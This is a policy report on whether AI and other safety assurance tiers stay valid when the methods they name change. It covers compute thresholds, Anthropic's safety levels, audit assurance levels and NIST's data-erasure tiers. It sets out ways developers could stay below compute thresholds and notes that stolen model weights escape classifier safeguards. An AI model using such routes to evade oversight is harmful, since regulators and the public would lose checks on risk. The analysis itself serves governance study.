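# Whether safety assurance tiers remain valid when the method they name changes

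## What an assurance tier is and where a method enters it

An assurance tier is a level on a scale of how much protection a system needs, or how much confidence an assessment of it deserves. Laboratories that handle dangerous microbes work at one of four biosafety levels, and makers of aircraft software work to levels that rise with the harm a failure could cause. AI developers and legislators have recently adopted tiers too, mainly for the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models.

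Tiers often refer to a particular technique, which this report calls the tier's method. It may be a way of making the system, a safeguard around it, or a kind of test. Methods change, in AI sometimes within months, while the text of a tier usually stays the same. Whether the tier still serves its purpose after such a change depends on the role the method had in it.

### Why people grade systems at all

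Regulators cannot give every system the treatment the most dangerous one needs, and they cannot reason about each one from scratch. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes a risk tier as a category of expected harm with responses set in advance. Its example is a grid of likelihood and severity. An 85% chance of a fairly insignificant harm and a 1% chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, while a 95% chance of the first and a 5% chance of the second might both be unacceptable. Each region of the grid has its own responses, from content filters up to a halt in development.

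A company that writes down its responses before it has the system has less room to argue that this one is an exception. Outsiders can also see how much risk the company is accepting on their behalf.

Those outsiders are the other reason for having tiers. An insurer or a hospital that buys an AI system cannot read the developer's test logs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that many details that bear on safety are confidential, often legitimately, and take an expert to interpret. So the insurer or hospital relies on the label. This is efficient, but someone who cannot inspect the reasoning behind a label is also badly placed to notice when that reasoning is out of date.

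### Protection and confidence

Some tiers grade how much protection a system needs. One example is the AI Safety Levels (ASLs) in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its Claude models. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the research organisation GovAI, the first version of the policy used ASLs to pair levels of capability with the protections each would require, and Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put those protections in place in time. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. It still uses ASLs to name the protections around its existing models, but no longer uses them to specify what future models will need.

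Other tiers grade how much confidence an assessment gives. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers. In an AAL-1 audit, which typically takes a few weeks, auditors work mainly through the model's API and take the company's statements largely at face value. Nobody can yet carry out an AAL-4 audit, in which auditors would verify continuously and expect to catch even deliberate deception.

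The two scales are easy to confuse. Level 3 on Anthropic's scale refers to strong protections around a model, while Level 3 on the AAL scale would mean that auditors had investigated thoroughly, over several years and with full access, regardless of what they found. A high AAL therefore doesn't imply that a company's safeguards are good. Brundage and colleagues note that an auditor could in principle reach a high-assurance conclusion that the safeguards are very poor.

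Confidence tiers also match effort to risk, but the effort is the auditor's. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-3 or AAL-4 engagement several million dollars a year. Paying for the higher level makes sense where a mistaken audit would do serious damage, but probably not elsewhere.

### Trigger, required safeguard and evidence rule

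A tier that grades protection has three parts. The trigger is the test that puts a system into the tier. The required safeguard is the protection the developer must then provide. The evidence rule defines what counts as proof that the developer has provided it.

Confidence tiers such as the AALs, by comparison, consist almost entirely of an evidence rule. Brundage and colleagues attach no particular safeguard to any level. They recommend AAL-1 as a floor for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, but otherwise leave open who needs which level. They do specify access and technique, with black-box access to the model at the lowest level, research into its internal workings at AAL-3, and checks on the hardware itself at AAL-4.

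A drafter can write a method into any of the three parts. The clearest example in a trigger is a training-compute threshold, which puts a model under closer scrutiny once its training has used more than a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP); 10^26 is a typical figure. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) observed in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that the European Union's AI Act and the American executive order then in force used compute mainly as an initial filter of this sort.

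The method in such a trigger is large-scale training, which is assumed to be how people make capable models. Koessler and colleagues tie the link between compute and risk to the current deep learning paradigm, and even within that paradigm they call training compute "a very imperfect proxy", meaning an easily measured stand-in for risk. More compute tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more danger, but either link can fail while the other holds.

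Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) names a method as a required safeguard. One row of a table in the policy covers AI systems that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical or biological weapons. For these systems, Anthropic itself plans to maintain or strengthen its ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers that must be at least as strong as the company's first version, called Constitutional Classifiers. These classifiers are separate machine-learning models that screen users' inputs and the main model's outputs so that the developer can block dangerous exchanges.

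In the next column of the same row, Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Restrictions on the model's behaviour are mentioned only as something the argument will probably need. The table therefore addresses the same danger with a method in one column and an outcome in the next.

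The version that includes the method assumes that users reach the model through a service the developer controls. Brundage and colleagues warn that a thief who has copied the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can run it without any of the public product's safeguards. Anthropic addresses this risk with separate security controls against theft, but the classifier requirement alone supports a conclusion about misuse only while the assumption holds.

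A method is hardest to notice in the evidence rule. Anthropic's early policy had testers spend 1% of compute on elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance, and keep a sixfold buffer between current models and the next dangerous capability. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic reported that in one domain it had not explicitly designed its tests to establish the buffer. It had relied on rough predictions because its techniques could not produce confident ones. Some tests had also left out basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step.

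A compute quota fixes how much effort testers put in, but it doesn't ensure that they use the techniques that matter at the time of testing. Anthropic dropped both figures in October 2024 because, according to the policy's changelog, specific methodologies may become outdated when new research arrives.

### Why drafters name methods anyway

The most obvious reason for a tier to name a method is that an inspector can check it. In 2024, Anthropic's plans for protecting model weights included a prompt from a hardware authentication device before an employee could get access. An inspector could find out in a morning whether the device is in use. It is much harder to judge whether a determined spy could still get at the weights, and two competent people might disagree. Compute has the same advantage. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), it is easy to measure and outsiders can verify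 it.

Requirements that are easy to check also take few staff to enforce. A regulator with a small staff can compare a reported FLOP count with a number in a statute, but it could not run months of adversarial testing on every new model. The price range for audits gives a rough idea of how much it costs to rely less on trust.

Developers like named methods because they can predict which duties will apply. Before a training run begins, a company can work out whether it will cross 10^26 operations and budget for the duties that follow, but it cannot predict with nearly as much certainty whether the finished model will be good at helping someone build a weapon.

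Anthropic has tried the alternative, replacing levels for future models with a general call for strong safety arguments. It concedes that one actor's view of good risk assessment and mitigation may be very different from another's. Naming a method settles that disagreement. The method may be the wrong one, but developers at least know what they have to do.

Another reason is that often nobody can measure the outcome. Caputo and colleagues give the example of a loss of human control over AI, whose severity is hard to estimate because the possible results vary so widely. Most risk management has therefore relied on capability tests, which are relatively simple to run. In such cases drafters have to use some stand-in for risk, but they can choose which one to use and how closely to tie the tier to it.

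These are good reasons, but they all concern how people apply the tier. They don't show that the method still tracks the risk. A FLOP count is just as easy to verify after it stops predicting risk, and a hardware key is just as easy to spot after attackers have learned to bypass it, so systems keep passing inspections.

### Naming a method without depending on it

Drafters can also name a method and allow others. Suppose a building code requires a door to hold back fire for thirty minutes, and adds that a solid timber door of a certain thickness meets the requirement. The timber door is then a means of compliance, a technique that the authority accepts as one way, but not the only way, to meet the requirement. A manufacturer with a new composite door can still qualify by showing that it lasts the thirty minutes. If the code had required timber, the composite door would fail no matter how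 well it resisted fire.

Anthropic's wording on classifiers comes close to this. The company adds that specifics may change as long as its measures stay equally or more robust. Someone then has to judge what "equally robust" means for two quite different techniques, which removes some of the easy checking that made the named method attractive.

A safety case, which departs further from the fixed list, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces its formal introduction in Britain to the nuclear industry in 1965 and places it in a tradition of goal-setting regulation, which favours flexible arguments fitted to a particular context over prescriptive standards. In principle, a developer with a new technique can write a new argument without anyone having to amend the rule.

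Feakins and colleagues object to a proposal from AI safety researchers to turn safety-case arguments into hard standards, because this would give up the flexibility that led regulators to adopt safety cases. They also repeat an old worry from safety engineering about "paper safety", where the case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what everyone had already decided. A regulator who asks for arguments avoids tying the tier to one method, but depends on someone being able to tell a good argument from a bad one.

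### The question

People use tiers to assign duties and to draw conclusions about risk. They infer, for example, that a model below the compute threshold needs no special scrutiny, or that an AAL-2 audit would have caught sloppy safety practices. A tier remains valid if a system's place in it still supports those conclusions.

An assurance tier can lose its validity while remaining legally in force. A rule ordinarily stays in force until someone amends or repeals it, but it supports a conclusion only while certain facts about methods remain true. If developers learn to get the same capability out of less training, the threshold in the statute doesn't change, and a company below it still complies with the law. But an insurer or a legislator can no longer draw the same conclusions from the company's being below the threshold.

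Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state explicitly the conditions under which they are valid, and to lapse automatically when a key assumption fails. Few statutes work that way, and a label on a product or in a company's policy can remain for years after the reasons for it have stopped applying, without anyone having broken a rule. So for any tier that depends on a method, the question is whether a system's place in the tier still gives people good grounds for their conclusions about risk once another method appears, and, if it does not, who is in a position to find out.

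## What it means for a tier to lose its validity

A school can't directly observe how well a child reasons, so it gives the child a test and draws conclusions from the score. People use assurance tiers in much the same way, and psychologists have spent decades working out when such conclusions are justified.

### Validity belongs to a conclusion

The classic account of validity is Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), which deals with qualities, such as anxiety, that testers have to infer from indirect signs. Cronbach and Meehl thought it naive to ask simply whether a test is valid: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The same test can support one conclusion but not another, so each conclusion needs its own evidence.

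Nobody can say whether a tier is valid until someone states what they want to conclude from it. For example, Anthropic's classifier requirement can support conclusions about what users of the company's own service can do, but not about what a thief could do with a stolen model.

Forty years later, Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* put more emphasis on circumstances. A score depends on who takes the test and in what setting, as well as on the questions, so researchers have to keep checking whether it means the same thing for new people in new settings. He therefore calls validity "an evolving property". His definition of a score is broad enough to cover a tier, since it includes any summary of observed regularities, even those in objects and institutions. He had already written in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* (1990) that validity is a matter of degree and that new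 findings can strengthen or undermine it.

One of Cronbach and Meehl's examples, taken from the psychologist Harold Gulliksen, closely resembles a change of method. Suppose pupils start being coached for an intelligence test and their scores go up. The test is still a good measure of intellectual functioning if the coaching also improves their schoolwork, but a poor one if they have only become better at taking tests. Scores rise in both cases, so someone has to look at the schoolwork to tell which has happened. An assessor faces the same problem when AI developers find a new way to get their models through a safety test.

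### Tiers as rules that are sometimes wrong

A tier is also a rule, and rules give wrong results in some cases even when nothing has changed. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, uses the minimum driving age as an example. Lawmakers forbid anyone under sixteen to drive because they want responsible drivers on the road. The ban is over-inclusive because it bars some fifteen-year-olds who would drive responsibly, and under-inclusive because it allows many reckless adults to drive. Lawmakers know this when they pass it. According to DeCew's review of Schauer's book on the subject, Schauer doesn't regard such rules as defective; counterexamples only raise the question of whether to keep the rule or revise it.

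A new method matters to a tier's validity if it changes how many systems are placed in the wrong tier, or how much harm those systems can do. One dangerous model below a compute threshold doesn't show that the threshold has lost its validity, because a few such models probably existed when the rule took effect.

Schauer adds that even a rule that seems to fit its purpose perfectly may produce a bad result in circumstances its drafters could not have imagined. Philosophers of law call this open texture. New methods can create such circumstances.

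Some officials correct the mistakes as they come up. Schauer describes decision-makers who treat a rule as a rule of thumb and set it aside when following it would defeat its purpose. Others treat the rule as binding even when it leads to the wrong result, and Schauer calls a rule treated this way entrenched. Most real decision-making lies somewhere between the two. Entrenchment makes a tier predictable for developers, but it also means that officials keep applying the tier to systems it no longer fits.

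Making an exception to a rule also seems easier than extending the rule to cases its wording doesn't cover. If a restaurant has a "No dogs allowed" rule, an official who lets in a well-behaved guide dog claims little extra authority. An official who extends the rule to bears and pigs claims more, and someone could reply that the drafters mentioned only dogs because they meant only dogs. Schauer warns that this asymmetry depends on which kind of official error one fears more. If he is roughly right about the asymmetry, though, regulators will find it easier to exempt a harmless system from a tier than to bring in a dangerous one that the wording misses. Developers also have good reason to ask for exemptions and little reason to ask for extra duties.

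### The argument, premise by premise

In the following argument that a change of method can undermine a tier, M is the method the tier assumes and N is the newer one.

1. People take a system's place in the tier as support for a conclusion about risk.
2. It supports that conclusion because systems that use M have a certain property.
3. Systems that use N lack the property.
4. So, for systems that use N, a place in the tier does not support the conclusion.

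Regulators draw a conclusion about risk even from a compute threshold that serves only as an initial filter. They leave the models below it alone, which makes sense only if they think those models are unlikely to be very dangerous. I expect most tiers also involve a conclusion about risk on at least one side of the line.

It is harder to tell whether the support comes from the method. Suppose one inspector approves a fire door because it is made of thick timber and she knows how timber burns. Another inspector sets fire to a sample door and watches it for thirty minutes, so he hardly needs to know what the door is made of. Both may put the same label on the door. The wording of a tier therefore doesn't always show how much the tier depends on M, and one has to ask what evidence the assessors used.

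Showing that N lacks the property takes more than showing that N differs from M. Cronbach and Meehl point out that physicists speak of the temperature of the sun and of a gas in a room, although they measure the two in entirely different ways. Physicists can do this because a well-supported theory connects both measurements to the same quantity. Similarly, if engineers understand why M makes systems safe, they can often work out whether N does too.

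Often they don't understand it well enough, and when N first appears nobody knows whether it has the property. Cronbach and Meehl argue that practitioners should not rely on a test until its proponent has shown that its predictions hold up, and that a new interpretation of the test requires fresh data. If the same standard applies to tiers, the argument needs only the weaker premise that nobody has yet shown that N has the property. The result is also weaker. The conclusion about risk is unsupported for systems that use N, but it may still be true.

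The three premises don't establish the conclusion, because systems that use N might lack the property and still be safe for some other reason. A steel door doesn't char slowly as thick timber does, but it may still hold back a fire. The argument also needs the premise that nothing else about N makes these systems safe, so anyone who wants to declare a tier invalid has to look for a substitute for the property first.

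### When a tier survives

Let C be the criterion that assessors actually measure, such as a test result or a FLOP count. A tier survives the change from M to N if

P(harm | C, M) = P(harm | C, N)

In words, among systems with the same measured result, those that use N are as likely to cause harm as those that use M. Learning the method does not help an assessor who already knows C predict harm. This formulation is the report's own, but statisticians have long called the underlying idea conditional independence.

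Most users of a tier don't need exact equality. If N is safer than M at the same value of C, the tier wastes some effort but puts nobody in danger. If N is slightly less safe, the difference may not matter either. An insurer, for example, mainly wants to know whether the probability of harm is still below the level it assumed when setting the premium.

An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose 90% of systems are safe and 95% of safe systems pass a test. With method M, 5% of unsafe systems also pass. Out of 1,000 systems, 855 safe ones and 5 unsafe ones pass, so 0.58% of the systems that pass are unsafe. If a new method lets 60% of unsafe systems pass, perhaps because it removes the signs the test detects, then 855 safe and 60 unsafe systems pass, and 6.6% of them are unsafe.

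That is about eleven times as many. A buyer who chose at random, without any test, would get an unsafe system 10% of the time. The label cut this risk by a factor of 17 under the old method, but cuts it by only about a third under the new one. The test looks almost the same from outside. The overall pass rate rises from 86% to 91.5%, which developers could easily present as progress.

The change is even harder to see while the new method is still rare. If one system in ten uses N, about 1.2% of all systems that pass are unsafe. That appears only modestly worse than before, even though systems that use N account for 57% of the unsafe ones that pass. An assessor can notice this only by recording which method each system used, as well as whether it passed.

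A tier can also fail even if the test works as well as before. Suppose N doesn't make unsafe systems harder to detect, but half of the systems made with it are unsafe. The test still stops 95% of those, but 5% of the systems that pass are unsafe, nearly nine times the original share. Judging whether a tier is still valid therefore requires some idea of how common unsafe systems are, as well as evidence that the test can still detect them.

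In real cases, the numbers are usually much harder to get. Nobody can count how often a new method leads to a catastrophe that has never happened. Assessors then have to reason about how the method works, or find a setting where they can check the outcome directly.

### Five results of a new method

When a new method arrives, a tier can end up in any of these positions:

- It misses cases that carry the risk, because systems that use the new method don't set off its trigger. The tier is then under-inclusive.
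- It catches cases that don't carry the risk, and so becomes over-inclusive.
- Systems get an empty pass. They meet the wording, but their doing so gives no evidence of safety, as when software tests run every line of a program without checking any of the results.
- Nobody can apply it, because the new kind of system doesn't have the feature that the wording refers to.
- It still works.

A risky system remains risky whether a tier misses it or gives it an empty pass, but the empty pass is harder for buyers to notice. If the system falls outside the tier, a careful buyer can at least see that nobody has assessed it. After an empty pass, the buyer has a certificate and may assume the risk was assessed. Messick describes a similar problem in exams, which he calls construct-irrelevant easiness. A pupil who already knows the passage in a reading test gets a high score because of that familiarity,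 and the teacher has no reason to suspect it.

One new method can produce several of these results at once, because the result depends on the requirement. Data erasure is a good example, because researchers can put known data on a drive, erase it by the approved method and then look for what is left.

### Erasing flash drives with methods made for magnetic disks

Organisations that discard computers need to erase the data on them. Two techniques have long worked reliably on magnetic hard disks. Overwriting replaces the old data with new data, and degaussing exposes the disk to a strong magnetic field. Wei, Grupp and colleagues wrote in *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives* (2011) that they knew of no public demonstration of bulk data recovery from an overwritten hard disk.

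Solid-state drives store data in flash memory chips, which are not magnetic. Flash can't overwrite a small piece of data in place. When a computer changes a file, the drive's controller writes the new version elsewhere on the chips and updates an internal map. The old version stays where it was, but the computer can't see it. Wei and colleagues put 1,000 small files on one drive and found as many as 16 outdated copies of some of them.

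Overwriting worked on hard disks because the new data landed on the same physical spot as the old, which does not happen on flash. To find out how much this matters, Wei and colleagues filled drives with an easily recognised pattern, applied an erasure technique, took the drives apart and read the chips directly. Their equipment cost $1,000 to build, and they estimated that a simpler version would cost as little as $200 and take only moderate skill.

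The researchers exposed seven flash chips to a degausser that can thoroughly erase modern hard drives, and all the data on every chip remained intact.

Overwriting whole drives worked better. Two passes were usually enough, but one drive still held about 1% of its data, or 1 GB, after twenty passes. On another drive, a commercial version of a four-pass US defence standard either removed everything or left a single copy of the pattern, depending on the order in which the researchers had first written the data.

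Wei and colleagues tried 13 published protocols for erasing individual files from solid-state drives, many of them government standards, and none worked in every case. They report that between 4% and 75% of the files' contents remained, although their detailed results include some runs with as little as 0.01%. Overwriting the drive's free space 100 times still left most of the deleted data in place.

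The researchers also tested the erase command that manufacturers build into many drives. Of the 12 drives they collected, eight reported support for it. One of these encrypted its data, so the researchers couldn't check the result. Of the other seven, four carried out the command reliably. Two had a bug that often made the command fail, but they reported the failure accurately. The last one reported success, but all of its data was intact and the researchers could still open its file system.

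That last drive is a clear case of an empty pass. So is a degaussed flash chip, since an organisation could truthfully certify that it had used an approved machine. The most instructive case may be a US Air Force instruction that Wei and colleagues describe as typical. It requires the user to fill the drive with zeros, then ones, then some other character, and to read the drive back to confirm that only that character is there. This check is sensible on a hard disk, but on a flash drive the computer reads through the same controller that hides the outdated copies, so the check can succeed while old data is still on the chips. The instruction's evidence rule depended on the same assumption as the erasure itself. In a talk abstract from the same year, *Issues and Trends in Reliably Sanitizing Solid State Disks*, Wei warned that such techniques could create "a false sense of security".

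A tier's requirement can also be impossible to meet or under-inclusive. A requirement to use the built-in command was impossible to meet on four of the 12 drives, three of which were removable USB devices whose connection standard doesn't include the command. Overwriting can't be used on damaged media or media that don't allow rewriting, according to the University of Tennessee's *Appendix 3 Sanitization Methods*. Wei and colleagues knew of only one government standard with guidance specifically for solid-state drives, and it covered only removable USB disks. It left out ordinary drives inside laptops, which carried the same risk.

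Over-inclusion is more doubtful. If a drive encrypts everything it stores, deleting the key should make the data unreadable, and the encrypting drive in the study did this in less than a second. A rule that also required several rounds of overwriting would then add hours of work without benefit. But this assumes that the drive deletes the key, which Wei and colleagues could not verify. Given the bugs they had found elsewhere, they thought it too optimistic to trust the manufacturer's word.

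Some requirements still worked. Four drives carried out the erase command, and overwriting twice erased the data on most of the drives where the researchers could check the result. Wei and colleagues concluded that drives need built-in erase commands whose results users can verify, which the technical standards of the time did not provide for.

### How NIST rewrote its erasure tiers

SP 800-88, a widely used guide to erasure from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has three tiers called Clear, Purge and Destroy. *NIST 800-88 Guidelines for Media Sanitization Explained*, a page by SEM, a company in the erasure business, gives the definitions from an earlier revision. Clear protects against simple, non-invasive attempts to recover data and covers every storage location that a user can address. Purge makes recovery infeasible even with state-of-the-art laboratory techniques.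 Destroy also makes recovery infeasible, and it ruins the medium.

These definitions depend mainly on what an attacker could recover and with how much effort. *NIST Special Publication 800-88, Revision 1* (Regenscheid, Feldman and Witte, 2015) describes erasure in general terms as making access to the data "infeasible for a given level of effort".

Tiers of this kind work rather well for flash drives. An overwritten solid-state drive with outdated copies still on its chips can qualify for Clear, because a person who plugs it into a computer will find nothing. It doesn't qualify for Purge, because a person with $1,000 worth of equipment can read the chips. Overwriting therefore supports the conclusion that the data is safe from a curious buyer of second-hand laptops, but not that it is safe from a determined spy, as Cronbach and Meehl would predict.

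The problem was the advice on how to reach the tiers. For flash memory, the edition that Wei and colleagues examined suggested overwriting the drive. The Air Force recommended the manufacturer's own procedures, and a third standard recommended fully erasing the chips according to the manufacturer's datasheet. Wei and colleagues found all three unsatisfactory. A careful definition was of limited use to someone who followed the recommended technique and assumed that it met the definition.

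NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025) replaced the 2014 edition in September 2025. According to its summary of changes, the new edition drops the details of nearly all techniques and tools and instead refers readers to IEEE 2883 (an engineering standard), National Security Agency specifications, or another standard approved by their own organisation. The exception is cryptographic erase, the deletion of encryption keys, on which NIST expanded its guidance. The new edition also discusses how to establish trust in a vendor's implementation, which the drive that falsely reported success had called into question.

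Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), who wrote the new edition, explained the approach in a draft published that July. They focus on the recorded data rather than the medium, and do not try to forecast future media. The draft also introduced what NIST calls logical sanitization, to account for cloud storage. Cloud customers usually can't get at the physical disk, so they could not carry out a requirement to destroy it.

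NIST can now leave its tier definitions alone when a new kind of storage appears, and let other bodies revise the techniques. But if the committee behind IEEE 2883 is slow to test the next kind of drive, organisations that follow its standard may be as badly misled as those that once overwrote flash drives on government advice. An organisation that is free to approve its own standard could also choose an outdated one.

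## Tiers set by training compute

AI laws that sort models into tiers usually do so by training compute. This assumes that capable models come from large-scale training, which was largely true when legislators settled on the first thresholds in 2023, but developers now have several other ways to make a model more capable.

### Why legislators count training compute

The case for counting compute rests on scaling laws, the finding that a language model's performance improves predictably as developers add data, compute and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). Large training runs are also expensive. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) put the cost of a 10^26 FLOP run at around $100 million, so a threshold at that level spares universities and small firms.

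Developers also know the figure early. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), they should estimate a model's compute before the main training run begins and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that it will cross the threshold.

The arithmetic is simple. For many large language models,

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (fragments of text) used in training. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens comes to about 10^25 FLOP. Developers can also multiply the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed in use. The Commission accepts estimates that are within 30%.

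### The thresholds and their status

| Rule | Trigger | Main duties | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Over 10^23 FLOP, and able to generate language, or images or video from text (indicative) | Technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | Applies since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Over 10^25 FLOP (presumption) | Model evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | Applies since August 2025 |
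| California, SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations; the fullest duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million | Published safety framework, transparency and incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Over 10^26 operations; main duties on large developers | Similar to California's | Signed; takes effect in January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Over 10^26 operations | Reports to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |

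The American order applied to any model trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". California's law reuses that phrase and also counts compute from later fine-tuning and other material changes by the developer. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law.

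The European rule defines its systemic-risk tier by capability and uses training compute as evidence of that capability. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model belongs in the tier if it has "high impact capabilities", and it "shall be presumed" to have them when its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, for example with poor benchmark results, but it bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards make a highly capable model safe enough to leave the tier.

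The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 and postponed many of its duties. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* points out that the duties on general-purpose models were not postponed. The Commission has been able to fine the developers of these models since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The training compute threshold is still 10^25 floating-point operations.

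### Fine-tuning, reuse and expansion

Pistillo and Villalobos support compute thresholds and want to close the gaps in them. They describe four techniques a developer could use to get a highly capable model while staying below a threshold. Three of them change how the developer trains the model.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on specially chosen data. It usually takes less than 1% of the original compute and mostly brings out abilities the model already has. The worry is a developer who stops the first run just below the threshold and then continues at length under the name of fine-tuning. To separate the two, Pistillo and Villalobos ask how much extra compute produces a detectable improvement. They want a 2% fall in the model's test loss, a measure of its prediction errors, because smaller changes could be noise. Under the scaling law they use, that takes

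0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

times the original compute, an increase of 14.4%. They round this to 15% and would count fine-tuning towards the threshold only above that level. The cut-off isn't watertight. They mention one technique that greatly improved performance on practical tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute.

European law counts fine-tuning by the original developer toward the 10^25 FLOP threshold for notification, but a gap remains when another company does the fine-tuning. The European Commission normally treats the second company as the provider of a new model only if it used more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose company A trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and company B fine-tunes it with another 2.5 × 10^24. The total exceeds 10^25, but B used only 31% as much compute as A, so on this criterion neither company has to notify anyone. The criterion is indicative,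 and the Commission could decide such a case differently if it heard about it.

The best-known form of reuse is distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Related techniques speed up the training of agents that learn by trial and error. In one experiment, agents trained this way needed about a tenth of the steps to match agents trained from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos conclude that reuse can reduce the compute needed by up to a factor of ten.

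That figure is probably closer to a ceiling than to a typical saving. Much of the evidence for it concerns how much smaller the students were than their teachers, and smaller students are often weaker. Where Pistillo and Villalobos plot performance directly, the best distilled models needed 60% less compute than ordinary ones, a 2.5-fold saving. They acknowledge that the underlying experiments were not designed to measure such savings.

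Even a modest saving in compute matters if the developer can hide the teacher. A company could train a teacher far above the threshold, never release it, and sell a student that falls below. Pistillo and Villalobos found that the AI Act didn't address this. The European Commission has since done so in the developer's favour, by not requiring the compute used to train the teacher to count towards the student's total. The developer must count the compute spent on generating private training data, but this is usually far less. The Commission also treats everything a provider does to a model after the main training run as part of the same model, so it might argue that the student is only a later stage of the teacher. The developer could reasonably cite the Commission's own counting rules in reply.

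Pistillo and Villalobos suggest covering the student model whenever its teacher is above the threshold. Similarly, the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

Model expansion starts with a trained model, adds untrained parameters and trains the larger result. Reported savings in training compute range from 20% to 76%, though the highest figure comes from an image model and the same technique saved about 60% on a language model. In the EU, a developer can't lower its compute count just by splitting the work into two runs, because the count includes the compute used to train any weights it builds on. The savings from expansion do lower the count, so if a model would have taken 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP from scratch and expansion halves that, the developer ends at 8 × 10^24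 and has no duty to notify.

Ordinary progress in training has the same effect on a much larger scale. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of two to six every year, which compounds to a factor of 8 to 216 over three years. If those rates held, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 might take between 5 × 10^22 and 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP in 2026.

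Whether this makes the European tier too narrow depends on which models the tier is meant to cover. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the European Commission expects the bar to rise as those models improve. By that definition, a model that only matches the best of 2023 no longer belongs in the tier. But if a 2023 model could help someone make a biological weapon, an equally capable model that costs a tenth as much is just as dangerous, even if better models now exist. So the threshold may continue to identify the most advanced models fairly well while missing more and more models that have a given dangerous ability.

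### Trading training for inference

The fourth route is to use more inference, the computation spent on running a finished model. Developers can improve results without extra training by letting the model reason for longer, or by generating many answers and choosing the best.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute per request improves performance about as much as using 100 times more training compute. With that much extra inference, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold, would perform roughly like one trained with 10^26 FLOP, which is ten times the European threshold and equal to the American ones. (Pistillo and Villalobos work through a similar case but miscount a 10,000-fold increase in inference as a 1,000-fold one.) Performance on most tasks then levels off, but in mathematics and coding it continues to improve,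 and 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more inference helps as much as 1,000 to 10,000 times more training compute.

These estimates come from an analysis that Villalobos and David Atkinson published at the research organisation Epoch AI in July 2023, more than a year before OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length. Pistillo and Villalobos also present data from 2024 that points to a similar rate. On a coding benchmark, a thousandfold increase in inference compute improved performance more than a hundredfold increase in training compute did.

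Other newer work gives reason to doubt a single exchange rate. The theoretical model of Ellis-Mohr and colleagues implies that the gain from inference varies with the difficulty of the task and the ability of the underlying model. Generating a thousand answers helps a programmer who can test each one, but it helps much less when nobody can tell which answer is right. A rate from 2023 also doesn't show how much today's reasoning models gain, so writing one into a statute would tie the law to another particular method.

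### Ord's argument

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that this trade-off could break the whole approach. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Ord's rule treats each tenfold increase in inference compute as equivalent to multiplying training compute by 10^0.7, or about five. By this rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute performs like one trained with 10^26.8 FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10^27. The studies behind his rule support exponents from 0.5 to 1. Even at 0.5, the model performs like one trained with 10^26 FLOP.

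Ord acknowledges that many ways of using extra inference compute plateau, and that a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times more compute might waste most of it. But he notes that developers are quickly pushing the plateaus back, and that OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model with 10,000 times the compute of its smallest reasoning model.

Cost is a more serious obstacle. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that heavy inference makes every request more expensive, so a developer with many customers may find it cheaper to train a larger model and accept the duties. Ord expects people to reserve large amounts of inference for a few important tasks. This is a concern for regulators because someone who wants help with a weapon needs only a few very good answers, so the price per request hardly matters.

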